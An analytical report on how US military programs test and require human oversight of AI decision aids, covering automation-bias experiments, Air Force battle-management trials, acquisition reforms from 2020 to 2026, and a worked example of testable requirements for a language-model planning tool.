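Both surveys also included something close to a confidence display, telling respondents in some rounds that the AI or analyst had undergone extensive testing and training for the task, and in others that this was still under way. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time after advice from the well-tested source, AI or human, and 4.6% after advice from the source still being tested. Young members of the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues elsewhere give overall switching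 rates about twice as high, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the percentages.

They interpret the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. It does show that cadets read the label and acted on it, following the AI more often when it was described as "well-tested". But in this experiment chance decided both the label and whether the AI was right, so the label carried no information about the AI's accuracy. In service the label should carry some information, but an aid that passes extensive tests over the sea can still do badly near an airport.

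In service, a label about an aid's testing would also be the same for every case, so it would not help the officer in the earlier worked example, who needed to know which cases were unfamiliar. That officer would need a confidence figure for each recommendation that was lower when the aid was more likely to be wrong. A program could use the aid's test results to check whether the figure met this requirement before paying for a trial with officers.

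Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, propose a more detailed display for pilots identifying aircraft. It divides the evidence from each sensor into belief that the aircraft is, say, an enemy, belief that it isn't, and ignorance. A single percentage doesn't show ignorance, so it might be 50% both when the evidence is evenly split and when there is none. The pilot should probably look for the cause of the disagreement in the first case and get more information in the second.

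The same display shows when sensors disagree, so the pilot can decide which to believe. Such a display might have helped the Patriot crew in 2003 see the Tornado's failure to reply as missing information rather than a sign of hostility. Couch and Miller report no user test of their design, so it is unknown whether pilots under pressure would read three numbers per sensor or only the overall answer.

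### The Air Force's decision trials

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI aids with serving personnel in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams, mostly from industry, spend a short period in Las Vegas building tools with and for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons.

The first trial, in the first half of 2025, covered working out which actions against a threat are possible and permissible. According to Aerospace America, average decision time fell by a factor of seven, and the crews dealt with significantly more problems. In Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025), the colonel leading the work said machine support could also improve the quality of decisions.

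The value of a sevenfold time saving depends on what the officers had been doing with that time. If they had spent most of it looking up fuel states and weapon ranges, the software removed drudgery without affecting their judgment, but it would be a concern if they had spent it asking whether the target was really hostile. Total time alone doesn't show which of these the software reduced.

In the second trial, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Department of War. An officer reviewing all of one company's solutions in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. The software was about as accurate as people. In one case 70% of its recommendations were valid, and the developers could have raised that to more than 90% by adjusting one algorithm. An officer can't use a list that long until it is narrowed,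 and if software narrows it, the officer depends on the software's choice of what to show.

TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the Air Force's enthusiastic press release with a speaker's more measured account at a conference days later. The tools sometimes made things up. The most useful number for a human-factors engineer would be how often the officers noticed these errors.

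In the third trial, seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on whole courses of action, such as how to get a bomber to its target with refueling and electronic support. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* reports that the software produced recommendations in under a minute, and that 97% of those from the best tools were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable.

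This compares the best software with typical people, which favors the software. It also compares machines working alone with people working alone, although the series is about teaming. If both figures held in war, an officer who approved a machine's plan without reading it would do about twice as well as one who planned without help. The trial is therefore strong evidence for using the software, but it is not evidence that officers would catch the 3% of plans that don't work. To test that, the Air Force would have to plant some unworkable plans and count how many the officers rejected.

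Host (2026) reported in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that the Air Force had seen faster decisions and better human-machine teaming in a battle management experiment that May, though analysis was still under way. The latest DASH trial, described in Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, ran for two weeks with a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. Researchers collected workload data, which is progress. Elizabeth Frost, who led the trial for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources, but operators may not use those resources to check the machine.

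The Army's best-known results are also about speed. Kahn and colleagues cite a CSET finding that 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting aid called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. With the same number of targets, each would get about one-hundredth as much staff time. This was not a planned experiment, so it can't show what happened to errors.

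The Army trust research by Mezzacappa and colleagues is closer to what a program needs, but their published summary gives no results on reliance.

### Making people decide first

Officers can provide an independent check by recording their own answer before they see the aid's. Everyone in both aircraft surveys did this. Neither survey had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether answering first reduced over-reliance. It may help explain why so few people switched to wrong answers, since people are often reluctant to change an answer they have given. The same reluctance would make them slower to accept good advice.

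Requiring officers to decide before they see the aid's answer conflicts with the purpose of the Air Force trials. Couch and Miller argue that a person can't be in the loop for a single decision while AI speeds that decision up, because someone who works through every step alongside the AI still works at human speed. This is slightly too strong, since an aid that gathers the fuel states and weapon ranges can speed up the officer's own thinking. But an officer who must reach a complete answer before seeing the aid's will not produce a plan in under a minute if it normally takes 19 minutes.

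Couch and Miller's solution is for the pilot to only supervise the AI as it combines sensor data and suggests an identification, but to take full part in the final identification. Cummings and Guerlain divided the missile task in much the same way. In both designs, the person spends their time on the step where they might know something the machine doesn't.

### From experiments to requirements

The table sorts the features by their effects. It leaves out deciding first, because neither survey isolated it.

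| What changed | Wrong advice and accuracy | Trust | Time or workload | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked recommendations added to a table of options | No more accurate overall; more mistakes when the ranking was wrong | Not measured | Faster | 64 undergraduates |
| More of the agent's reasoning and uncertainty shown | Better performance with an agent wrong in 3 cases out of 8 | Rose | No increase | People playing vehicle operators |
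| Source described as well tested | Cadets switched more often, though the label did not predict accuracy | Not measured separately | Not reported | 236 cadets |
| Cadets compared with the public | Cadets switched to wrong answers less than half as often | Almost the same | Same time limits | 236 cadets and 702 young adults |
| Software that generates plans | Software's plans more often viable; officers' error-catching not reported | Not reported | Much faster | Military operators |

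Transparency has the best support of the design features, and ranking looks risky when the person may have information the computer lacks. Neither result comes from officers using a modern AI aid. A program office that cited Mercado and colleagues to justify a language model's display would be assuming that people read a paragraph of fluent reasoning as critically as they read the display in the 2016 simulation.

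The table also shows why a contract can't rely on design alone. The largest difference in how often people followed wrong advice is between two groups who used the same screen. But training doesn't remove the need for a good screen. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from its case studies that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Incentives also matter. In Porter and Fealing's online study, the penalty for a mistake strongly affected how much people relied on their assistant. The cadets earned a little course credit for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were right.

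A program could run its own comparison of two screens, but this takes more data than testing one screen against a limit. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each screen needs roughly this many wrong recommendations:

n ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the over-reliance rates with the two screens. To detect a cut in over-reliance from 18% to 8%, about the gap between the public and the cadets, the program would need about 174 wrong recommendations per screen, compared with 29 for the smallest test of a 10% limit. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time, each screen would need about 3,480 cases, or 87 hours of work at 90 seconds a case. Detecting a cut from 65% to 35% would take only about 40 wrong recommendations per screen, so a program can test for large improvements early, while it is still choosing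 between prototypes.

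## Human-factors requirements in contracts under faster acquisition, 2020 to 2026

A program office has little reason to pay for a test of over-reliance unless someone requires it in writing, and that requirement has to pass through several documents before it binds a contractor. Since 2020 the Pentagon has opened faster routes for buying software, and in 2025 it began dismantling the process that approved requirements for the whole force. The faster routes can get prototypes to soldiers sooner, which should expose clumsy screens and missing features, but they don't ensure that anyone counts how often soldiers accept wrong advice.

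### How a requirement drops out

Suppose an air defense branch wants its officers to reject at least 90% of an aid's wrong labels. The branch first puts that figure in a capability document, which describes what the force needs before anyone has chosen a product. The program office then has to include it in the other documents.

| Document | What it should contain | How the requirement can drop out |
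|---|---|---|
| Capability document | The 90% figure and the conditions in which it applies | The writers ask for an "intuitive interface" instead |
| Solicitation | The figure, and credit for bidders with a good plan to meet it | Evaluators score only price and the aid's own accuracy |
| Specification and statement of work | A "shall" statement and the human engineering clauses that support it | The office removes them during tailoring |
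| Deliverables | An analysis of the officers' task and data from trials with users | The contract calls for a training manual but no data on users' errors |
| Test plan | Enough wrong labels to check the figure | Testers measure the aid without the officer |

An omission from the capability document is the hardest to fix because all later work is based on that document. Its most protected requirements are key performance parameters, which a program can't easily trade for lower cost or earlier delivery. *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop* (Ratanaphruks, 2026) cites an earlier complaint that programs often don't have to make HSI a key performance parameter, which makes it optional in practice.

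Ratanaphruks, a human factors researcher and strategy consultant, wrote the paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium. She attributes the loss of human-factors requirements at the solicitation stage to price. If the solicitation doesn't mention human factors, a bidder who adds $2 million for trials with trained officers is likely to lose to one who leaves them out. She takes both this explanation and the claim that solicitations frequently omit such requirements from earlier work, including that of the Army specialist Pamela Savage-Knepshield. She didn't count solicitations, so how often they omit the requirements remains unknown.

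A human-factors requirement can also have little effect even when it is in the contract. According to Ratanaphruks, human factors engineers at traditional defense contractors usually work in systems or safety groups that check compliance, and they have limited influence on design. Such a group could deliver the analysis the contract requires without any change to the screen design.

Operational testers can still check some of the human-factors requirements that earlier documents dropped. Under DoD Manual 5000.101, they evaluate whether users recognize unexpected behavior, even if the contract never mentions it. But if they found, for example, that officers accept 40% of the wrong labels, the government would probably have to pay for the redesign, because the contractor would have met its specification.

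### Three ways to buy a decision aid

In a major weapon program, the aid is often one part of a vehicle, ship or missile system. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) explains that in the Army, the office responsible for a ground combat vehicle usually manages any targeting aid built for it, and the vehicle's needs shape the contract and the test plan. The office then has to divide its attention between a requirement about wrong labels and the requirements for armor and engines.

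Until 2025, most such programs began with the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), through which the Joint Staff approved requirements, and then passed a series of formal milestones. Ratanaphruks says this process tended to treat human factors as paperwork for the reviews, with user feedback too infrequent to shape the software. One advantage was that a requirement that survived the early stages, such as the 90% figure, would still be there years later, and a tester who had never met its writers could hold the program to it.

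Under the software acquisition pathway, which the department set up in 2020, the office writes strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support during a planning phase. It then builds and releases the software in short cycles with frequent user involvement. Smith (2025), in *Augmenting Intelligence*, cites a March 2025 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed every part of the department to adopt the pathway.

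An office on this pathway can correct an omission that would have lasted for years in a weapon program. If officers accept many wrong labels in an early trial, the office can add a limit on such errors to the next cycle, but it can postpone that limit just as easily. Users tend to ask for features they can see are missing, such as a better map, and few will ask for a test of how often they make mistakes.

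The department also buys prototypes through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual procurement rules, and through competitions called commercial solutions openings. These help it reach companies that don't normally sell to the military, many of which offer a finished or nearly finished product. Ratanaphruks notes that bidders are particularly likely to leave out human-factors design work when the design already exists.

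The government has even less influence over design when it buys commercial AI as a service. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, say the department increasingly gets generative AI through licenses and shared platforms, such as its GenAI.mil service. The vendor has already designed the interface and may change the model at any time. MIL-STD-46855A poorly suits a subscription because it has contractors analyze users' tasks when designing a system.

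The buyer can still choose between products, run its own trial and negotiate the terms. Lugo and Davis point to an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-22, which supports contract terms for continued testing, rollback, and performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment. A military office could copy those terms even where the memorandum doesn't bind it, and add a limit on over-reliance to the standards. Without a right to refuse updates, the office could test one model with its officers and have it replaced by another a month later.

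### Ten software programs compared

Ratanaphruks examined whether the newer acquisition routes are associated with better attention to users. She scored ten defense software programs, most of them the Army's, on five equally weighted dimensions. Four covered the acquisition route, the contractor and the development practices. The fifth covered results, such as test reports, user satisfaction, training burden and adoption. She worked entirely from public sources, including press releases.

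The highest-scoring programs were TITAN, an Army ground station for intelligence and targeting; KRADOS, Air Force software for planning air operations; and the Army's headset program, SBMC/IVAS. All three used newer acquisition routes, and their contractors either had a background in commercial software or were traditional contractors working with such firms. Programs that began before the 2020s generally scored lower. Programs with higher scores on the first four dimensions also tended to have better results.

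Newer routes are linked to high total scores partly because the acquisition route counts towards the total. Comparing the first four dimensions with the results partly avoids this problem, but it relies on ten data points scored by one person. Ratanaphruks also acknowledges that newer programs may look better because testers and journalists have had less time to find their faults. She says the headset program's results score would probably have been lower before the company Anduril took over the program. She presents her findings as associations, not as evidence that the route caused the result.

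The Army's older intelligence analysis system, DCGS-A, had one of the lowest scores. Analysts found it so hard to use that many preferred commercial alternatives. The Army later changed its development methods and brought in a more software-focused vendor. Ratanaphruks judged that these changes largely addressed the problems. Users could identify this fault without a formal requirement because they experienced it every day.

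AFATDS, the system Army units use to plan and direct artillery fire, is an exception. Its contractors were more traditional, but it did well on both practices and results. While developing version 7.0, developers met regularly with soldiers and used their feedback to make design decisions. Specialists from MANPRINT, the Army's HSI program, also took part. This is some evidence that an older program can involve users well if its managers choose to.

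It also shows what developers typically ask users about. The feedback on AFATDS covered usability, workload and training burden, but not the over-reliance rate. Ratanaphruks' measures of results also leave it out. Under her method, a targeting aid could get a high score if soldiers adopted it eagerly and learned it quickly, even if they believed it when it was wrong.

### Whether the software pathway can handle AI

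Lugo and Davis took a hypothetical AI program through the pathway's planning phase to see whether its managers could learn what to do from official guidance. The program's decision aid combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, and a person makes the final decision. For comparison, they did the same with conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

They considered five areas of concern and rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction or specific content, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was nothing useful.

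| Concern | Rating for the targeting aid | What the guidance lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | Minimum content on the origin, labeling and versions of training data |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | AI-specific detail in the core documents; separate guidance supplies it |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and software |
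| Management after fielding | Partial | Definite triggers for retraining and renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A dedicated document, a review point and standard criteria |

Lugo and Davis found many principles for human oversight but no set point at which anyone must verify that the system makes oversight technically possible. A program can enter full development without a plan for oversight. They propose adding a branch to the pathway for AI programs, with mandatory content on oversight. This would stop an office from forgetting the subject, but the office could still fill the new section with the same general language.

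They also explain why users of AI need more help. They think ordinary usability and correctness checks are generally enough for a mission planner, who can compare a suggested route with known figures for fuel, weight and weather. A user of the targeting aid has to supervise uncertain recommendations, notice when the system is outside its expected conditions, and override it. The contrast is fair, but it may understate the risk for the mission planner, because Skitka's students also had accurate gauges to check against and most still followed wrong prompts.

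One author, who has worked in defense acquisition, assigned all the ratings. An "explicit" rating means that a manager can find clear directions, which may not be binding, since testing earned its rating partly through supplementary guidance. The human oversight rating may be slightly harsh, because Lugo and Davis leave DoD Manual 5000.101 out of their table of principal documents. The manual would require testers of their targeting aid to evaluate how users respond to unexpected behavior. It doesn't cover generative AI, however, so the rating would fit a language-model aid better.

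Their broader explanation of the problem is convincing. The conventional program could rely on established software practice where guidance was thin. For AI, the government "must already know to ask", as they put it, or the contractor will decide. For example, an office unfamiliar with automation bias is unlikely to write a requirement about it.

### The end of the joint requirements process

On 20 August 2025, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to shut down JCIDS within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The order returned control of requirements to the services after 22 years. Details followed on 7 November in the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a memo Feinberg signed.

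Under the memo, the council of senior officers that approved the services' requirement documents stops doing so, as far as the law allows, and instead ranks the most important operational problems each year. A new board recommends which solutions should get money from a central reserve. The Joint Staff had 120 days, until 7 March 2026, to rescind the JCIDS instructions and manuals.

The memo doesn't mention human factors, but several of its provisions affect them. The JCIDS manual was one of the documents through which the department applied HSI to requirements, so its removal leaves more to the services, which have their own HSI rules, including Army Regulation 602-2. Feinberg also told the services to review their requirements processes and remove "low-value-add review, approval, staffing, documentation, or certification". A human-factors review that only produces paperwork might deserve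 removal, but an official who has never seen a trial find a problem might also see no need for one that would reveal over-reliance on a decision aid.

The services must also give acquisition staff more flexibility to trade performance for speed or lower cost. For example, an aid might be ready except that officers reject only 70% of its wrong labels, when the target is 90%. Fixing the screen and repeating the trial would take four months. A manager could instead accept the lower figure and deliver on time. That could be the right decision for an aid that sorts supply requests, or in a war where the existing tool is much worse. The danger is that a manager may make the same trade without measuring how many wrong labels officers reject.

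The memo also sets up an office to run repeated experiments with industry on the highest-ranked problems, and the results can lead to funding from the reserve. If the experimenters planted some wrong recommendations in an aid's output, funding officials would see data on how much users rely on the aid before anyone had written a conventional requirement.

On the same day, the U.S. Department of War announced its Acquisition Transformation Strategy. The strategy has five pillars and renames the whole buying system the Warfighting Acquisition System, according to Crowell & Moring's *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (2025). It also replaces the executives who oversaw groups of related programs with portfolio acquisition executives, whose main job is to deliver capabilities faster. One of these executives could apply the same limit on over-reliance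 to every aid in a portfolio, so each office would not have to come up with one.

The strategy may change less than its name suggests. Schwartz (2026), in *Department of War Acquisition Reform*, points out that the Pentagon had tried some of the strategy's ideas before, including longer tenures for program managers and managing programs in portfolios. Others, such as buying commercial products, were already policy. Ending JCIDS is a more definite change because it removes a body of written rules.

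DoDI 5000.95, the department's HSI instruction, appears to have remained in force through the first months of the acquisition changes. Lugo and Davis's November 2025 list of governing documents includes the April 2022 version, and Ratanaphruks still treated it as policy in April 2026. But the November memo calls for officials to revise the 5000 series of acquisition policies, partly to remove references to JCIDS. Removing those references wouldn't weaken the duty to plan for users, but officials could make other changes during the revision.

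Having fewer joint rules at the start of a program makes the tests at the end more important. The services do most of that testing themselves, but the Pentagon's operational test office reviews their plans for the biggest programs. If the proposed budget cut goes through, the office will have fewer resources to spot plans that include no cases where the decision aid gives a wrong recommendation.

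### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 set out to make the military an "AI-first" force. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, describes it as a shift from principles to timelines. It created seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Finding and expanding new ways to fight with AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support |
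| Ender's Foundry | AI-enabled simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into capabilities faster |
| Project Grant | Changing how the department approaches deterrence |
| GenAI.mil | Access to AI at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office and administrative work |

Agent Network is the most relevant to decision aids and is apparently the source of the battle management agents that the chief digital and AI officer announced in June. Ender's Foundry could provide simulations in which testers plant wrong recommendations.

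The memorandum gave the services 30 days to hand over catalogs of their data. It also calls for vendors to make their latest models available to the military within 30 days of public release and treats this as "a primary procurement criterion", which favors bidders who update quickly. Courtney doesn't report any similar advantage for bidders who can show that officers catch the model's errors.

Thirty days is a short time for the department's existing procedures. Courtney says permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months. A small reliance test could fit more easily. The 29-officer trial described earlier, for example, needs less than an hour from each officer. Preparation is harder, because testers have to find out how the new model fails and build cases from those failures. An office could probably finish within the month if it kept a group of officers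 available and a stock of cases with known answers, but probably not if it started from nothing.

Courtney also notes that each service decides what counts as enough evidence, including the sample size, and doesn't have to accept another's results. If the Air Force showed that its officers caught a model's errors, the Navy wouldn't have to consider that result. Officers in different jobs may well rely on the same model differently, so repeating some tests of reliance makes sense. But with a shared method, the Navy wouldn't have to design the trial again.

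Hegseth also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. DoDI 5000.95 and DoD Manual 5000.101 are department policies, so the board could presumably waive many of their provisions. Courtney describes the board as reactive, taking up obstacles case by case, so a human-factors requirement would be at risk mainly when a program office complained that it was causing delay.

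Congress added a possible counterweight in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, signed three weeks before the memorandum. Section 1533 requires the department to form a team from across its organizations by June 2026 to develop a framework for assessing AI models, covering performance standards, testing procedures, security and ethical principles. The team could include tests of the people using a model, but the listed subjects mostly concern the model.

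### The case for speed

People who favor fast acquisition argue, with good reason, that a written requirement is a prediction about what will matter, made before anyone has used the product. If the prediction is wrong, the program spends years complying with it. Soldiers using a working prototype can discover in an afternoon what a committee failed to anticipate. Each month of delay also leaves other soldiers with the old system, which causes mistakes too.

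Smith, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, recommends that buyers let the intended users try an AI system in their normal surroundings before purchase, with only a short introduction. She says that users are typically the ones who discover AI failures, and that a buyer who learns of these failures early can reject the product cheaply. In a fairly small experiment, her institute found that a vision system trained to spot tanks in green countryside was useless in a desert, a setting that even a long specification might not have mentioned.

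The history of Patriot also supports this view, because formal testing found the misclassified tracks before 2003 but did not lead to a full fix. If crews had used the system early, among many friendly aircraft, they might have complained loudly enough to get something done. Hegseth argued more generally in his January memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

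Smith doesn't extend her advice to weapons or other extremely high-risk systems. Her trials are subjective by design, and a buyer rejects a product if the people trying it find it untrustworthy. This works when those people can tell that a product is bad, but a fluent language model may seem trustworthy even when it is wrong. Smith also warns that users with very high expectations may decide they don't need to check.

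Over-reliance is also an unusual fault because the people affected don't know it has happened. Soldiers will complain about a menu they can't find, but they can't report that they accepted a wrong label until somebody learns what the target really was.

Rare errors make this worse. Suppose ten soldiers try an aid on 20 contacts each, and one label in 500 is wrong in a particular, dangerous way. The chance that the error appears among the 200 labels is about 33%. If soldiers reject such labels only about 35% of the time, as Skitka's students did with wrong prompts, the chance that anyone notices the error falls to 13%.

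After 12 monthly sessions, the chance that somebody has noticed the error rises to about 81%, which is a strong point in favor of continuous user involvement. But this assumes that the aid keeps making the same error. If the vendor released a new model every month and the military adopted each one, every version might get only one session, with a 13% chance that somebody notices its error. The calculation also assumes that the error is as common in the sessions as in war. Users will not see an aid confuse airliners with fighters on a training range without airliners.

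Wide use would reveal the error much sooner. With 1,000 soldiers each checking 20 contacts a day, it would occur about 40 times daily. The soldiers would reject about 14 of those wrong labels and accept the other 26. The developers might hear of the error within a day. This may be an acceptable way to find a fault in software that schedules truck repairs, but it isn't acceptable for an aid that identifies aircraft to shoot down.

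A program can run a proper test during early use. The sessions already bring together soldiers, a prototype and developers who can change it. If the office planted one wrong label in each soldier's 20 contacts, three sessions with ten new soldiers each would produce 30 wrong labels, enough for the smallest test of a 10% limit. If the model changed between sessions, the office would need to test all 30 soldiers at once. Either way, it would need permission to mislead the soldiers briefly, someone to record what they did, and a contract requiring the developer to act on the result.

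## Writing human judgment as a system requirement

A trial with planted errors needs a pass mark, and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't supply one. To turn the phrase into testable requirements, a program office can first name the decision that belongs to the officer, then divide the work between officer and machine, time the officer's tasks, and finally list what the officer needs in order to disagree. The resulting "shall" statements deal fairly well with catching errors, but they help much less when the officer has to choose between two defensible plans.

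### An illustrative case

In a hypothetical case, an Army brigade, a unit of several thousand soldiers, uses a language-model tool to draft and rank courses of action, which are alternative plans for a mission. When a bridge collapses or an enemy unit appears, the tool reads the latest reports, drafts three courses of action and recommends one to the duty officer at brigade headquarters. At busy times it makes 12 recommendations an hour.

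Such tools exist. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, which drafts courses of action within seconds from text or images. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists several American projects, including Defense Llama and Thunderforge, a planning platform being tested with US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. It is harder to establish how well these tools work because, as Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, secrecy has kept public evaluations of complete systems scarce.

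Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover headquarters software like this, but the Pentagon's ethical principles do. Like the directive, the principles use the word "appropriate" without defining it, which leaves the program office to interpret it.

### The decision that belongs to the officer

The tool's recommendations can involve moral decisions, though a contractor might argue that they involve no decision about force because the tool doesn't fire anything. Van Diggelen argues in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) that a decision is a moral one if it affects values such as people's safety, even when the effect comes further down the chain of decisions. A plan that sends an armored column through a village meets this definition, even though nobody may shoot until hours later.

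The office could therefore write: "The duty officer decides whether to adopt, change or reject each recommended course of action. The tool shall not send an order to any unit before the officer has decided."

To rank courses of action, the tool has to weigh speed against casualties and the risk to civilians. If the developer sets that balance, the developer makes part of the commander's decision. The commander should set these priorities before the operation, and the tool should display them beside the ranking. A language model may follow written priorities only loosely, so a tester should reverse them in a few cases and check whether the ranking changes as it should.

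### Dividing the work

Park and colleagues divide military planning into four parts: mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis of those courses and the final decision. The table assigns the work in each part.

| Part of planning | The tool | The duty officer |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | Extracts facts and limits from orders and reports | Checks the facts that matter most |
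| Development | Drafts at least three courses | Can add a course or change one |
| Analysis | Estimates time, fuel, losses and risk to civilians | Compares the estimates with the commander's priorities |
| Decision | Recommends one course | Adopts, changes or rejects it |

If the officer participated fully only in the last row, as in Couch and Miller's design, checking would be quicker, but an error in the first row can make everything below it wrong. For example, if the tool relies on yesterday's report and treats a destroyed bridge as intact, all three of its courses might cross that bridge, and an officer who compares them carefully will still choose a bad plan. Park and colleagues similarly warn about wrong predictions of what the enemy will do. The table therefore has the officer check some facts as well as choose between plans.

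### The time budget

The office would next break the officer's check into tasks and time each one by watching experienced officers use a prototype.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Read the recommended course and the tool's reasons | 60 seconds |
| Open the sources for the three most important facts | 120 seconds |
| Compare the course with the commander's priorities and limits | 45 seconds |
| Look at the next-best course and why it ranked lower | 75 seconds |
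| Decide, and record the reason | 60 seconds |
| **Total** | **6 minutes** |

At 12 recommendations an hour, the sum is short:

12 × 6 minutes = 72 minutes of checking per hour

72 ÷ 60 = 120% of one officer's time

36 ÷ 60 = 60% of the time of each of two officers

One officer doing nothing else could check only ten of the 12 recommendations each hour. More likely, the officer would save time by dropping a task, and the easiest to drop is opening the sources, because the screen looks the same to anyone who hasn't opened them. Each check would then take four minutes, so 12 would take 48 minutes, or 80% of the hour. The officer would seem to be coping but wouldn't find out about the bridge.

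If two officers split the recommendations between them, each would spend 36 minutes of every hour checking, leaving 24 for the radio, briefings and everything else. If both checked every recommendation, each would again need 72 minutes per hour, so they wouldn't have time to give every recommendation a second opinion.

Recommendations also won't arrive at even five-minute intervals. If they arrive at random and the checks vary widely around an average of six minutes, the standard queueing formula for two people gives a 45% chance that a recommendation has to wait, and an average wait of about 3.4 minutes. A course of action that the brigade must adopt within five minutes would often expire before anyone had finished checking it.

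The calculation translates the need for human judgment into a staffing requirement. Keeping two officers on duty around the clock in 12-hour shifts takes four officers per brigade. If the brigade can't spare them, the program has to cut the number of recommendations or make each one quicker to check. With one officer busy 60% of the time, the limit would be six recommendations an hour.

### What an officer needs in order to disagree

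For their MITRE guide, McDermott and colleagues collected military users' comments about planning software. The users wanted to check facts before orders went out and to see the assumptions behind a result. The guide turns such comments into "user stories", short statements in which software teams record what someone wants and why. For example, a planner might want access to the sources behind an order. User stories are easy to write, but they contain nothing a tester can measure.

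For the brigade tool, the list of what an officer needs might be:

- the source and age of each fact that decides the ranking
- the assumptions behind the estimates
- the information that the tool did not consider
- the courses that the tool ranked lower, and why
- the chance that the recommendation is unsound

The third item is the hardest to provide. McDermott and colleagues include it among their general requirements, but a language model can't list all the information it lacks. The software around the model can at least list the reports it left out because they arrived late or were too long. An officer who sees the latest bridge inspection on that list knows to read it first.

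The guide also requires automation to generate options that are "operationally distinct". Without that condition, a tool could offer three versions of the same plan with different departure times. Another requirement is that people can draft their own solution independently of the machine, which would help an officer who dislikes all the options offered.

### Five requirements

The next table gives the resulting requirements, which refer to sound and unsound recommendations. These terms need defining because a course of action isn't right or wrong in the way an aircraft label is. A recommendation is unsound if it relies on a factual error, breaks a limit the commander has set, or can't be carried out with the forces available. A second-best plan still counts as sound.

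| Subject | Requirement | Measure | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and uncertainty | The tool shall show the source and date of each fact that decides the ranking, and the probability that its recommendation is sound | Sources support the facts in at least 95% of cases; of recommendations that the tool rates 80% likely to be sound, 75% to 85% are | Independent planners review a sample |
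| Rejected options | The tool shall give the officer access to at least two lower-ranked courses, with the reason for each ranking | Access within 10 seconds; at least one course operationally distinct in 90% of cases | Timed demonstration; planners who don't know the ranking compare the courses |
| Over-reliance | Trained duty officers shall be able to use the tool at its peak rate while adopting fewer than 10% of unsound recommendations and rejecting fewer than 10% of sound ones | Both rates, with 95% confidence | Trial with planted errors |
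| Time to check | The tool shall queue its recommendations so that, with two officers on duty, each gets six minutes of an officer's time, and shall mark as unchecked any that expire first | Six minutes available for at least 95% of recommendations; an average of no more than 40 minutes of checking per officer per hour | Time log from the same trial |
| Model updates | The contractor shall not put a changed model into service until officers have repeated the trial with it | The limits on over-reliance and under-reliance | Test report and a log of model versions |

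A contractor may object to the over-reliance requirement because it can control the tool but not the officers, but there is a precedent for such a requirement. The *Human Systems Integration Requirements Pocket Guide* (Simpkiss, 2009), written for the Air Force, reproduces an approved requirement that begins "Operators shall be able to read the XX display". It also specifies day and night use and requires a device that lets operators keep their heads up. The contractor had to build something that people could use to perform a task, and the requirement for the brigade tool has the same form.

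Simpkiss also advises writers to state what a system must achieve and to leave the design open. The requirements on sources and rejected options are too prescriptive by that standard, but they are worth keeping because a tester can check them on an early prototype in an afternoon. The trial comes later, when a redesign costs more. The requirement on model updates belongs in the statement of work, which sets out the contractor's tasks, because it doesn't concern the tool's design.

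The trial would take longer than one for aircraft labels. Each officer in a pair gets six recommendations an hour, so the 29-officer design described earlier, with 20 cases per officer, would take each officer more than three hours. The review of the tool's probabilities also needs a large sample, because planners would have to judge about 250 recommendations to estimate a rate near 80% to within five percentage points.

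### Choosing the limit

In Simpkiss's format, the writer gives a threshold and an objective. The threshold is the minimum acceptable value, written with "shall". The objective, written with "should", is the value beyond which improvement would have no military use. The writer also explains why those values matter and cites the supporting analysis by page and paragraph. The 10% limit in the table would not meet these requirements because no analysis supports it.

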